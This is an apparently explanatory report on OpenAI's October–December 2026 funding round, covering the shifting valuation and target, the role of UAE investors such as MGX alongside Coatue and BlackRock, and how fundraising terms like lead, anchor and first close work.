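# UAE funds, Coatue and BlackRock in OpenAI's October 2026 funding round

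## Why OpenAI was raising money, and how such a round works

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of a few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the autumn of 2026 it set out to raise up to $30 billion, a target it later cut to $20 billion. News outlets named funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the investment firm Coatue and the asset manager BlackRock as leaders of the funding round or possible participants in it. The UAE funds are examples of Gulf capital, which is money from state-owned or ruling-family investors in the Arab Gulf states. Observers disagree about what it means for such money to go into frontier AI. Most of the deal's terms became public through unnamed people who spoke to reporters, so understanding the deal depends heavily on what words like "lead", "commit" and "close" mean in fundraising.

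### What the money is for

OpenAI spends more than it earns. When it announced its previous round, in March 2026, it put its revenue at $2 billion a month (OpenAI, 2026). By the third quarter, annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Yet the company made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). That figure includes pay in the form of shares, so the cash loss was smaller.

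The main expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train AI models and run them for customers. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that in February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI had earlier cited more than $1.4 trillion for AI infrastructure "in the coming years". That figure had no end date, so some of the apparent cut may only reflect a shorter period.

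Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year, while OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026. It forecasts more than $280 billion for 2030. If that forecast holds, customers might be paying for the computers by then, but the company needs outside money in the meantime. OpenAI also can't simply drop the $600 billion plan if sales disappoint. The technology news site The Information reported in July that the company already had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments, though that total doesn't show how firmly each contract binds it.

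OpenAI justifies spending ahead of its income by arguing that more compute makes better models, which make better products, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute. The argument may be right, but someone has to pay for the compute before that revenue arrives. Investors had put in more than $180 billion by September 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Banks had offered far less. At the end of March, OpenAI had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

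### The March 2026 round

Most of that money came, or was to come, from one deal. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI closed a round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Three technology companies supplied nine-tenths of it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The remaining $12 billion came from many funds and from individuals, who invested over $3 billion through banks. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, was one of several co-leaders. Coatue and funds affiliated with BlackRock also took part, so the investors named in October had already invested in OpenAI.

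OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", meaning investors had promised it but not necessarily paid it. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. SoftBank split its $30 billion into three equal instalments, which its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* dates to 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Without Amazon's conditional money and SoftBank's two later instalments, at most $67 billion could have reached OpenAI in the first days of April.

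SoftBank did not have the cash on hand either. It borrowed $10 billion on the day it paid the first instalment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The loan came from a bridge facility, which is short-term borrowing that covers a company until longer-term funding arrives. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it borrowed another $10 billion for the second instalment.

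### The stock market listing that moved to 2027

A company that has outgrown private investors usually turns to the stock market, where its first sale of shares is called an initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explains that a confidential filing lets regulators review a company's finances before the public can see them. Outsiders following the autumn round therefore had no published prospectus to check the reported numbers against.

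OpenAI had expected to go public in 2026, but by the end of June the New York Times had reported that it was leaning towards 2027. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that a leading consideration at the time was the recent IPO of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, gave a different reason: chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027".

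Altman offered a third reason on 11 September, the week a researcher's public resignation from rival company Anthropic set off a wave of alarm about AI safety. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He may well have meant it, but the reports of a delay and Friar's remark to staff came earlier, so the September alarm cannot have caused the initial delay. Garfinkle wondered in print whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to talk about than present concerns. By early December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027.

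Whatever the motive, the delay put off the large sum that an IPO would bring, and also Amazon's conditional $35 billion unless OpenAI reached the milestone first. The autumn round was meant to provide money in the meantime. OpenAI pitched it to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO, according to a CNBC report summarised in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

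### From first talks to money in the bank

A round is a single occasion when a company raises money by selling shares, or instruments that can turn into shares. Holloway, which publishes guides for startup founders, calls a round "priced" when an investor pays a fixed sum for a fixed portion of the company, so everyone can see what one share costs.

Investors normally submit terms first, and a lead investor then negotiates the valuation with the company, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. The lead also commits a large share of the money, typically the largest. The Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor* adds that smaller participants tend to accept the terms the lead has agreed.

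Investors have a practical reason to follow a lead investor. Somebody must examine the company's accounts, contracts and prospects before investing, and this work, called due diligence, is slow and expensive. IMD's *Adventures in VC* (2025) surveyed 88 venture capitalists and asked why they would rather follow than lead. The most common answer, at 57%, was that the startup already had a good lead, while 31% said the amount they would invest did not justify a deep investigation. A lead may also take a seat on the board and settle disputes among the other investors.

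These accounts describe young companies that need a lead investor's approval. OpenAI was, or believed it was, in a stronger position. Stanciuc reported that in early October it had no lead investor and presented investors with a price it had set itself. Investors could still refuse that price, and OpenAI lowered it within the month after some of them objected.

The term "lead investor" has no strict legal definition, as a fundraising coach pointed out on Product Hunt, a website where startups present their products. OpenAI named six co-leaders for its March round: SoftBank, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, the investment firm TPG, and client accounts that the asset manager T. Rowe Price advises. With so many co-leaders, it is hard to tell from the title who negotiated the price.

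An anchor investor makes a large early commitment that encourages others to join but, unlike a lead investor, need not help negotiate the terms. OpenAI named Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the anchors in March. Only SoftBank was also a lead investor, although Amazon invested the most. In the autumn, reporters used both "lead" and "anchor" for the UAE investors, but the word "anchor" alone does not mean that an investor negotiated the terms.

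Being "in talks" does not commit investors or the company to a deal. If talks go well, the lead investor and the company set out the main commercial terms in a term sheet, which is usually also non-binding, according to Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms. Investors become committed when they sign the final agreements, which can contain conditions, as Amazon's did. They then pay all at once or in stages.

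The stages can be months apart. SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI on 31 March 2025, including money from co-investors. It paid $7.5 billion in April at what it called the first closing, and the final $22.5 billion at a second closing on 26 December, nearly nine months after the commitment, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

In a round with many investors, the first close is when the first group signs and pays, while the round stays open to others. The company gets some cash early, and hesitant investors can see that someone else has gone ahead, though the rest may still not follow. On 31 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) described $11 billion of the autumn round as secured and warned that the $20 billion goal was "not completed proceeds". Bloomberg's sources first said on 6 November that investors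 had wired the $11 billion.

### Pre-money and post-money valuation

When a company sells new shares, its pre-money valuation is what the parties agree it is worth before the new money goes in. Its post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money.

Suppose a company has 90 shares and everyone agrees it is worth $90. An investor pays $10 for ten new shares at $1 each. The pre-money valuation is $90, the post-money valuation is $100, and the investor owns 10%. If the $90 had been the post-money valuation, the company would have been worth $80 beforehand, and the same $10 would have bought one-ninth of it, or about 11%.

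Suppose the company, with its 100 shares, raises money again the next year at a pre-money valuation of $150. Each share is then worth $1.50, and the first investor's stake has gained 50%. That gain matches the rise from the old post-money valuation ($100) to the new pre-money valuation ($150). Comparing the two post-money valuations would count the new investors' cash as growth.

Similarly, SoftBank invested in March at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and adding the $122 billion that investors committed gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion. That total includes money that Amazon might never have to pay. It is also an extrapolation, because investors agreed to buy only about 14% of the company and the total applies their price to the rest. By late October, OpenAI was asking for a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 47% above the March post-money valuation, leaving aside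 any shares issued in between.

### Whose money it is

The investors in these rounds also differ in whose money they manage and who they answer to. A venture fund collects money from outside backers, known as limited partners, and buys stakes in companies that may grow fast. The fund usually has a fixed life, and its backers want their money back with a profit when it ends. IMD attributes venture capitalists' preference for quick returns to these constraints. Holloway's *Understanding Venture Capital* defines venture capital as finance for early-stage companies. OpenAI is no longer one, but venture firms such as Sequoia Capital still joined the March round.

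An asset manager invests money for clients such as pension funds, insurers and private savers. It charges them a fee, and they keep the gains and bear the losses. OpenAI's list of its March investors reflects this by naming "affiliated funds of BlackRock" and "accounts advised by" T. Rowe Price. A headline about BlackRock investing in OpenAI usually means that BlackRock has put its clients' money there.

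A sovereign investor is an investment company or fund that a state owns or directs, such as Temasek, which belongs to the government of Singapore and took part in the March round. It often has no outside backers expecting their money back by a set date, so it can hold a stake for decades. It can also pursue goals other than profit, such as new industries at home or access to a technology. Many sovereign investors behave much like any other large shareholder, and state ownership alone does not reveal what one of them wants from a particular deal. But the state may have other business with the company. In October, one person told CNBC that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the investment.

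## What was reported between September and December 2026

Most of the news about the autumn round came from Bloomberg, CNBC, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. Their unnamed sources may well have had a stake in the outcome. An investor who thinks the price is too high benefits from reports of weak demand, while OpenAI benefits from reports that the round is nearly full. The reports may still be accurate, but these incentives are a reason to keep track of who said what, and when.

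### The September pitch

The first valuation reported in the press was lower than the one OpenAI later sought. On 16 September, Hilotin reported in Gulf News, in *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, that OpenAI was talking to major backers at $1.2 trillion. Stanciuc dates the first report that OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion to the end of the month, and that report named no investors. A $1.4 trillion valuation was about 64% above OpenAI's valuation in March, six months earlier.

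CNBC's sources said that investors approached OpenAI with proposals in September and that OpenAI then opened discussions about a round, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. This fits OpenAI's use of the word "opportunistic" in its pitch. It is also the version that most flatters the company, since a firm looks stronger responding to offers than seeking money. Neither account establishes whether the $1.2 trillion came from those first proposals. If it did, OpenAI responded by asking for about a sixth more.

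### Bloomberg's report of 5 October

On Monday 5 October Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was talking to several UAE funds, including MGX, about helping to anchor a round of at least $30 billion. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, the funds might form a consortium and had discussed investing up to $10 billion between them, a third of the minimum target. BlackRock was discussing whether to take part and might invest alongside the consortium. No investor had committed at this stage, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the size and participants could change.

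OpenAI was also sounding out existing investors. It had held talks with the University of California's endowment, and the venture firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had discussed adding to their stakes. OpenAI, BlackRock and Thrive declined to comment, and MGX, Andreessen Horowitz and the university did not respond.

With no lead investor in place, OpenAI gave prospective investors a fixed pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 鲍 in *报道：OpenAI正与阿联酋基金、贝莱德洽谈300亿美元融资轮*. This was the most unusual part of the report.

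When a company sets a fixed price for its shares, investors decide only how many to buy, if any. This saves the company from negotiating, which it has little reason to do when it has more willing buyers than shares to sell. But no outsider has tested the price by examining the accounts and investing a large sum. The company learns that it has asked too much only when orders fall short, and then it has to sell fewer shares, lower the price, or both. OpenAI reduced both the number of shares it was selling and their price within four weeks.

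### A lower price on 22 October

On Thursday 22 October, CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a reduced pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and Coatue leading the round. CNBC's sources asked for anonymity because the details were confidential. OpenAI told investors that day that it wanted their signatures by the end of the following week, 30 October. It had not yet settled the final size of the round.

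Also on 22 October, Bloomberg put the reduction at $150 billion, or about 11%. Its sources said Coatue was in talks to co-lead the round and again cautioned that details could change. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Coatue did not immediately respond.

The Financial Times added that the price was lower because some investors had objected to the higher one. Dina notes that the newspaper cited documents it had seen. Whoever leaks a document may have a motive, but its contents do not depend on anyone's memory or choice of words. The lower price is therefore among the better supported facts about the round, most of which rest on conversations.

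It is less clear who brought the price down. OpenAI had no lead investor on 5 October, and 17 days later CNBC reported that two sets of investors were leading the round. The UAE funds and Coatue may have negotiated the reduction, as lead investors normally do, but Dina's summary of the Financial Times report does not identify the investors who objected. OpenAI may equally have cut the price for all investors because demand was weak, and found its lead investors afterwards.

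### The target falls to $20 billion

On 30 October, the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced its target by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, citing people with knowledge of the matter. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that some investors had cut their commitments while shares in AI companies were falling. The Financial Times expected the first close to raise less than the new target. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had so far raised less than half of the original $30 billion.

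The Financial Times expected investors from the UAE, including MGX, to be the largest backers, in a deal that would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund also planned to invest. Wealthy individuals would be able to buy in later at the same valuation. OpenAI, MGX, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and Reuters could not reach Founders Fund.

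BlackRock does not appear in Dina's summary of that list, in the summaries of Bloomberg's and the Financial Times' later reports, or in Reuters' report of the first close. These omissions are weak evidence against its involvement, because reporters may not have heard about every investor. But the public evidence for its involvement has not changed since early October, when it was in talks.

Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish the round before its rival Anthropic went public, because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and listed in November, while OpenAI's round was still open.

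### The first close on 6 November

Two sets of reports on Friday 6 November described slightly different stages of the deal. That morning in New York, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed a report without naming its original outlet. According to that report, the UAE group, including MGX, would be the largest investor and had committed several billion dollars. SoftBank and Coatue were each still discussing investments of several hundred million. OpenAI planned to raise up to $20 billion in two parts and expected to finish within weeks.

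Bloomberg then reported that the first part of the money had arrived. People cited in 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资* (2026) said about $11 billion had reached OpenAI's account by that Friday. One of them expected the rest in the coming weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion. OpenAI was also working with investment banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors. It declined to comment.

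Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, confirmed the amount and the valuation through its own source. The same person could have spoken to both newsrooms, but Reuters also spoke to two investors about the round. The timing is plausible too, since EconoTimes had on 31 October described $11 billion as secured. Investors may have signed by the 30 October deadline and paid during the following week.

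The $11 billion was a little over half of the reduced target and 37% of the original $30 billion. OpenAI still had to raise up to $9 billion.

### The extended deadline

On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time because demand was still weak. Faisal puts the amount secured at about $11 billion, the same as on 6 November. A shortfall was new for OpenAI, which had usually raised more than it planned in its rounds since the release of ChatGPT.

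金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市* (2026) lists the investors whom the Financial Times's sources expected to take part: MGX and other UAE investors, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. Not all of these investments were final. The plan to sell to wealthy individuals seems to have gone badly with at least one adviser's clients. The adviser told the newspaper that none of them was interested, and that this had not happened before in a fundraising by an AI laboratory. Other advisers may have found buyers. The newspaper also heard of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

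This time OpenAI replied, saying that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter, that the part from business customers had doubled, and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. OpenAI was responding to doubts about its business, and did not confirm or deny anything about the round's size, price or investors.

The most recent accounts are Faisal's article and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026), both dated 2 December. Both retell the Financial Times report, and neither has news of a second close.

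OpenAI's target and price, and the investors that reporters named, changed as follows.

| Date | Outlet | Target | Valuation | Named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September | The Next Web | $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion | None |
| 5 October | Bloomberg | At least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion pre-money | In talks: MGX and other UAE funds, BlackRock, University of California endowment, Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz |
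| 22 October | CNBC | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion pre-money | Leading: UAE investors, Coatue |
| 30 October | Financial Times | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Likely largest: UAE investors, including MGX. Planning to invest: Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz |
| 6 November | Bloomberg | Up to $20 billion, with $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | First close: Coatue, T. Rowe Price. Wider round: SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, UAE consortium |
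| 6 November | Reuters | Originally up to $30 billion, with $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | SoftBank, MGX |
| 1 December | Financial Times | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Expected, not all final: MGX and other UAE investors, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz |

### Where the reports conflict

Bloomberg gave the original price as $1.4 trillion, but the two investors who spoke to Reuters remembered $1.5 trillion. The difference between pre-money and post-money valuation cannot explain the gap, because adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives only $1.43 trillion. More likely, OpenAI floated a range in September before it settled on a figure. The Financial Times wrote of "at least" $1.4 trillion and the report that 钛媒体 relayed gave "up to" $1.5 trillion, which could both describe the same range. By 5 October, Bloomberg's sources gave $1.4 trillion as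 the fixed price. OpenAI later came down by 11% if measured from $1.4 trillion, or by 17% if measured from $1.5 trillion.

Reports also differ on the round's original size. Bloomberg consistently reported a goal of at least $30 billion, while CNBC and Reuters reported up to $30 billion. If $30 billion was a minimum, OpenAI has reduced its goal by more than the headline figure of $10 billion.

A more important disagreement is over who led the round. On the same day in October, CNBC reported that UAE investors and Coatue were "leading" it, while Bloomberg reported that Coatue was only in talks to co-lead. Both could be describing the same negotiation, if CNBC's sources considered Coatue's role settled and Bloomberg's did not. The later report of Coatue's intended investment makes CNBC's wording harder to accept, at least if a lead investor is supposed to put in the largest share. If Coatue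 was discussing several hundred million dollars, even $900 million would be less than 5% of a $20 billion round. Coatue could still have negotiated terms on behalf of others, or agreed early and lent its name, but no report describes it doing either. The case that the UAE investors led is stronger, since the Financial Times and the report in 钛媒体 both named them as the likely largest backers. That would make them anchor investors, though not necessarily the ones who set the price.

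The lists of investors in the first close also differ. Bloomberg's sources said Coatue and T. Rowe Price were in it, and named SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as other investors in the wider round. Bloomberg had earlier reported that a UAE consortium was taking part in the round. The two investors cited by Reuters said that SoftBank and MGX participated in "the funding", which in context appears to mean the $11 billion but could mean the whole round. The lists are compatible if neither is complete, and nothing suggests that either was meant to be. Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and MGX may all have paid by 6 November, or SoftBank and MGX may have signed up for the round and been due to pay later.

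The Financial Times report of 1 December does not resolve this. It named MGX, SoftBank and Coatue among the investors expected to take part, and added that not all the investments were final, which would be odd if these investors had paid a month earlier. They may have paid one part and been negotiating another, or the caveat may have applied only to other investors. SoftBank paid OpenAI in stages in 2025, so a split payment would be consistent with its past practice.

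Some apparent conflicts between the reports come only from the retelling. 鲍 gives the size and valuation of the March round as a tenth of their true values and calls the planned $30 billion a company record, although investors committed about four times as much in March. Deutscher gives the new valuation as $1.25 billion and lists Microsoft as a possible participant, apparently because it took part in earlier rounds. Deutscher also writes that Bloomberg's sources did not name the backers of the first close, but 凤凰网 takes two names from Bloomberg's report of the same event. Bloomberg may have added the names after its first version.

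### Money received, commitments and talks

Only the $11 billion counts as money received. Bloomberg and Reuters both reported it from people close to the deal, and the Financial Times used the same figure in December. Coatue and T. Rowe Price are the most likely contributors, because Bloomberg specifically placed them in the first close. MGX and SoftBank probably contributed too. No outlet has reported how much any of the four paid. If SoftBank and Coatue each invested less than $1 billion, as the report in 钛媒体 implies, more than $9 billion came from others. The UAE group is the most likely source of much of that, but this is an inference, and the amount of UAE money OpenAI has received is not public.

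The largest reported commitment is the UAE group's several billion dollars, which may overlap with the $11 billion. This figure comes from a brief item relaying another outlet's reporting, so it deserves less weight than the first close. In October, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz planned to invest, and in December they were still only expected to do so. Investors can scale back such plans, as some did when AI shares fell in October. The reports do not give an amount for any of the three firms, so their plans cannot be counted toward the gap of up to $9 billion.

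The remaining claims concern talks. Bloomberg reported discussions of an investment of up to $10 billion by the UAE funds, at a price OpenAI has since abandoned. Other talks concerned an agreement for more computing capacity and possible investments by Thrive Capital, the University of California's endowment and BlackRock. BlackRock has not said whether it would invest.

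## The UAE funds: MGX and the investors around it

Reporters expected a group of UAE investors to invest the most in OpenAI's autumn round, but they have named only one of them, MGX. MGX had bought OpenAI shares several times before and also owns part of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It is one of a few Abu Dhabi investment companies that share some directors, so it is hard to say how many separate investors "UAE funds" covers.

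### How Abu Dhabi set up MGX

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi is the largest and holds most of the oil, and its ruler is also the country's president. Abu Dhabi has invested its oil income abroad through state funds for decades. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi decided it needed a separate investment vehicle for AI after the launch of ChatGPT, and dates the idea to 2023. That vehicle, MGX, launched in March 2024.

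MGX has two founding partners, Mubadala and G42. Mubadala is a state-owned fund worth $385 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. It had already invested in the chip designer AMD and created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2009, according to TRENDS MENA. G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that works in AI, cloud computing and data centres.

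MGX's founding partners, Mubadala and G42, already had business ties. SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024) notes that Mubadala took a stake in G42 in 2020 and that the American firm Silver Lake also owns one. Mubadala and G42 had also built companies together, including the data centre operator Khazna. The phrase "founding partner" doesn't specify how they divided ownership of MGX.

According to Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX*, the company's mandate covers AI infrastructure (such as data centres), semiconductors, and core AI technologies and their applications. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and its rivals fall into the last category. MGX also has a large infrastructure business, which includes a partnership with BlackRock. Kruppa and Gardizy reported in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*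 that MGX would be the biggest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, an American operator that a group of investors was buying for $40 billion.

SWFI adds that MGX was created under Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council and "on behalf of Abu Dhabi". According to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi launches major AI investment strategy*, the council is responsible for developing and carrying out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. MGX therefore began as an instrument of public policy.

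### Sheikh Tahnoon and the board

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, has chaired MGX from the start. When MGX launched, he also chaired the AI council. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) lists his public offices as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and National Security Adviser. In October 2026 he met Fialkow, co-founder of the venture firm General Catalyst, to discuss possible collaboration.

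Tahnoun bin Zayed also heads a much older fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which is one of the emirate's main sovereign investors. He presided over its board meeting on 26 November, which the UAE's vice president and Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended, as the Abu Dhabi newspaper الاتحاد reported in *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026).

MGX's first board had four other members. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, became vice-chair. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who had run Mubadala's direct investments, became MGX's chief executive. The others were Jassem Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao. The board has changed little. Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao attended its October 2026 meeting, along with Martin Edelman, according to the state news agency's account in البيان's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

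### Where the $49 billion came from

According to Caproasia, MGX started with money from the Abu Dhabi government and a goal of managing $100 billion. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund. On 1 July MGX put the total at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*).

Bloomberg's sources described the backers as sovereign wealth funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions. MGX described them as institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. These two public descriptions don't name any backers or give a breakdown, so it is impossible to work out how much of the $49 billion came from outside the Gulf.

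*阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese summary by 卜, reports that Bloomberg's sources also said Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. Dina concludes that MGX now looks less like a traditional Gulf sovereign fund and more like a global asset manager, raising money from its network "instead of writing cheques from the state". The comparison is fair, but the remark about cheques may go too far. Regional sovereign wealth funds invest state money, and Abu Dhabi owns several of them. If Mubadala or the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put money into the fund, some of the supposedly outside capital came from the emirate itself.

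The fund's legal form resembles an asset manager's. The public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, lists MGX Fund I LP as a limited partnership dating from 8 May 2024 and managed by MGX Fund Management Limited. In a limited partnership, the backers supply the money and the manager picks the investments, so a foreign pension fund that invested in Fund I would not normally vote on whether to buy more of OpenAI.

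MGX had already invested part of its $49 billion Fund I when OpenAI sought money in the autumn. The fund had been investing while it was still raising capital, and by July it had backed 14 companies, according to an MGX statement that Reddy quotes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI among them, along with SpaceX, TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At least part of MGX's existing OpenAI stake therefore belongs to Fund I and its backers. It is not public whether the new investment would also come from Fund I or from other Abu Dhabi money.

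Outside backers also expect cash back. At the October board meeting, the directors discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash early. MGX is a sovereign investor because of who directs it, but it can't wait as long for returns as a fund with no outside backers.

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX has invested in three competing developers of frontier AI. It counts its part in OpenAI's March 2026 round as its fifth follow-on investment (a further purchase by an existing shareholder), according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Including its first purchase, MGX has bought OpenAI shares at least six times.

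Some of that money went to OpenAI employees rather than the company. Aletihad (2026) reported in February that MGX made its fourth follow-on investment by buying shares from them. Because the shares already existed, the sale gave OpenAI no money to spend on compute.

The purchases with a clear public description are these.

| Developer | Date | Transaction | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Round at a $300 billion valuation | Further investment |
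| OpenAI | By February 2026 | Share sale by employees | Buyer, fourth follow-on |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion round | Co-lead, fifth follow-on |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation | Co-lead, already a shareholder |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation | Participant |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | IPO | Bought more shares |
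| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion round | Participant, already a shareholder |

The dates of the 2026 rounds come mainly from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since merged with SpaceX, which MGX has also invested in. The dollar figures are for whole rounds, and none of these accounts gives the amount MGX paid, which could be a tiny fraction of the total even for a co-lead of a $122 billion round.

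Only the Anthropic stake has its own figure. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing share price on 19 November. That gain is as large as the entire sum OpenAI was trying to raise. It is the difference between what the shares are worth and what MGX paid, so the whole stake must be worth more than $20 billion. The gain is unrealised because MGX has not sold the shares, so it could still shrink.

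In Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*, MGX's investment chief explains why the fund backs rivals: OpenAI has the advantage with consumers, Anthropic serves businesses, and xAI will win in robotics. These markets have not stayed separate. OpenAI said in December that its revenue from business customers had doubled, which puts it in direct competition with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that MGX does not know which developer will win and can afford to own part of each. Doing so would make sense both for an investor seeking profit and for a government that wants good relations with every leading supplier.

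MGX's other AI holdings include Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery, and Databricks, which helps companies build AI applications with their own data. Combs (2026) reported in August, in *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*, that Coatue also invested in the $5 billion Databricks round. MGX and Coatue had backed the same company weeks before reporters linked both to OpenAI's new round.

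### The unnamed members of the consortium

No report has named a second UAE fund. Bloomberg and the Financial Times both wrote of several UAE investors and identified only MGX.

Mubadala would be an obvious candidate to invest in the round, since it helped found MGX and has its own business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi at the start of November, one of them concerning Mubadala's investments. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions the agreements and the funding talks together but does not name Mubadala as a participant in the round, and the agreement alone does not show that it is one.

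Other Abu Dhabi money was moving into AI at the same time. *Alpha Dhabi commits $1bn for global AI investments* (Khan, 2026) reported on 26 October that Alpha Dhabi, an investment holding company, had committed $1 billion to AI companies worldwide through a fund called Alpha Wave III. Nobody has linked that commitment to OpenAI's round, but it shows that the possible UAE investors extend beyond the well-known sovereign funds, and that it would be unwise to guess who took part from the timing.

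Readers may also wrongly take "several" to mean that the funds are independent of one another. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and the head of Mubadala sits on MGX's board. If the unnamed members are Abu Dhabi's large state funds, the consortium would be several pools of money overseen by a small, overlapping group of directors. An investor from Dubai or a private family company would judge the price more independently.

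### From "up to $10 billion" to "several billion"

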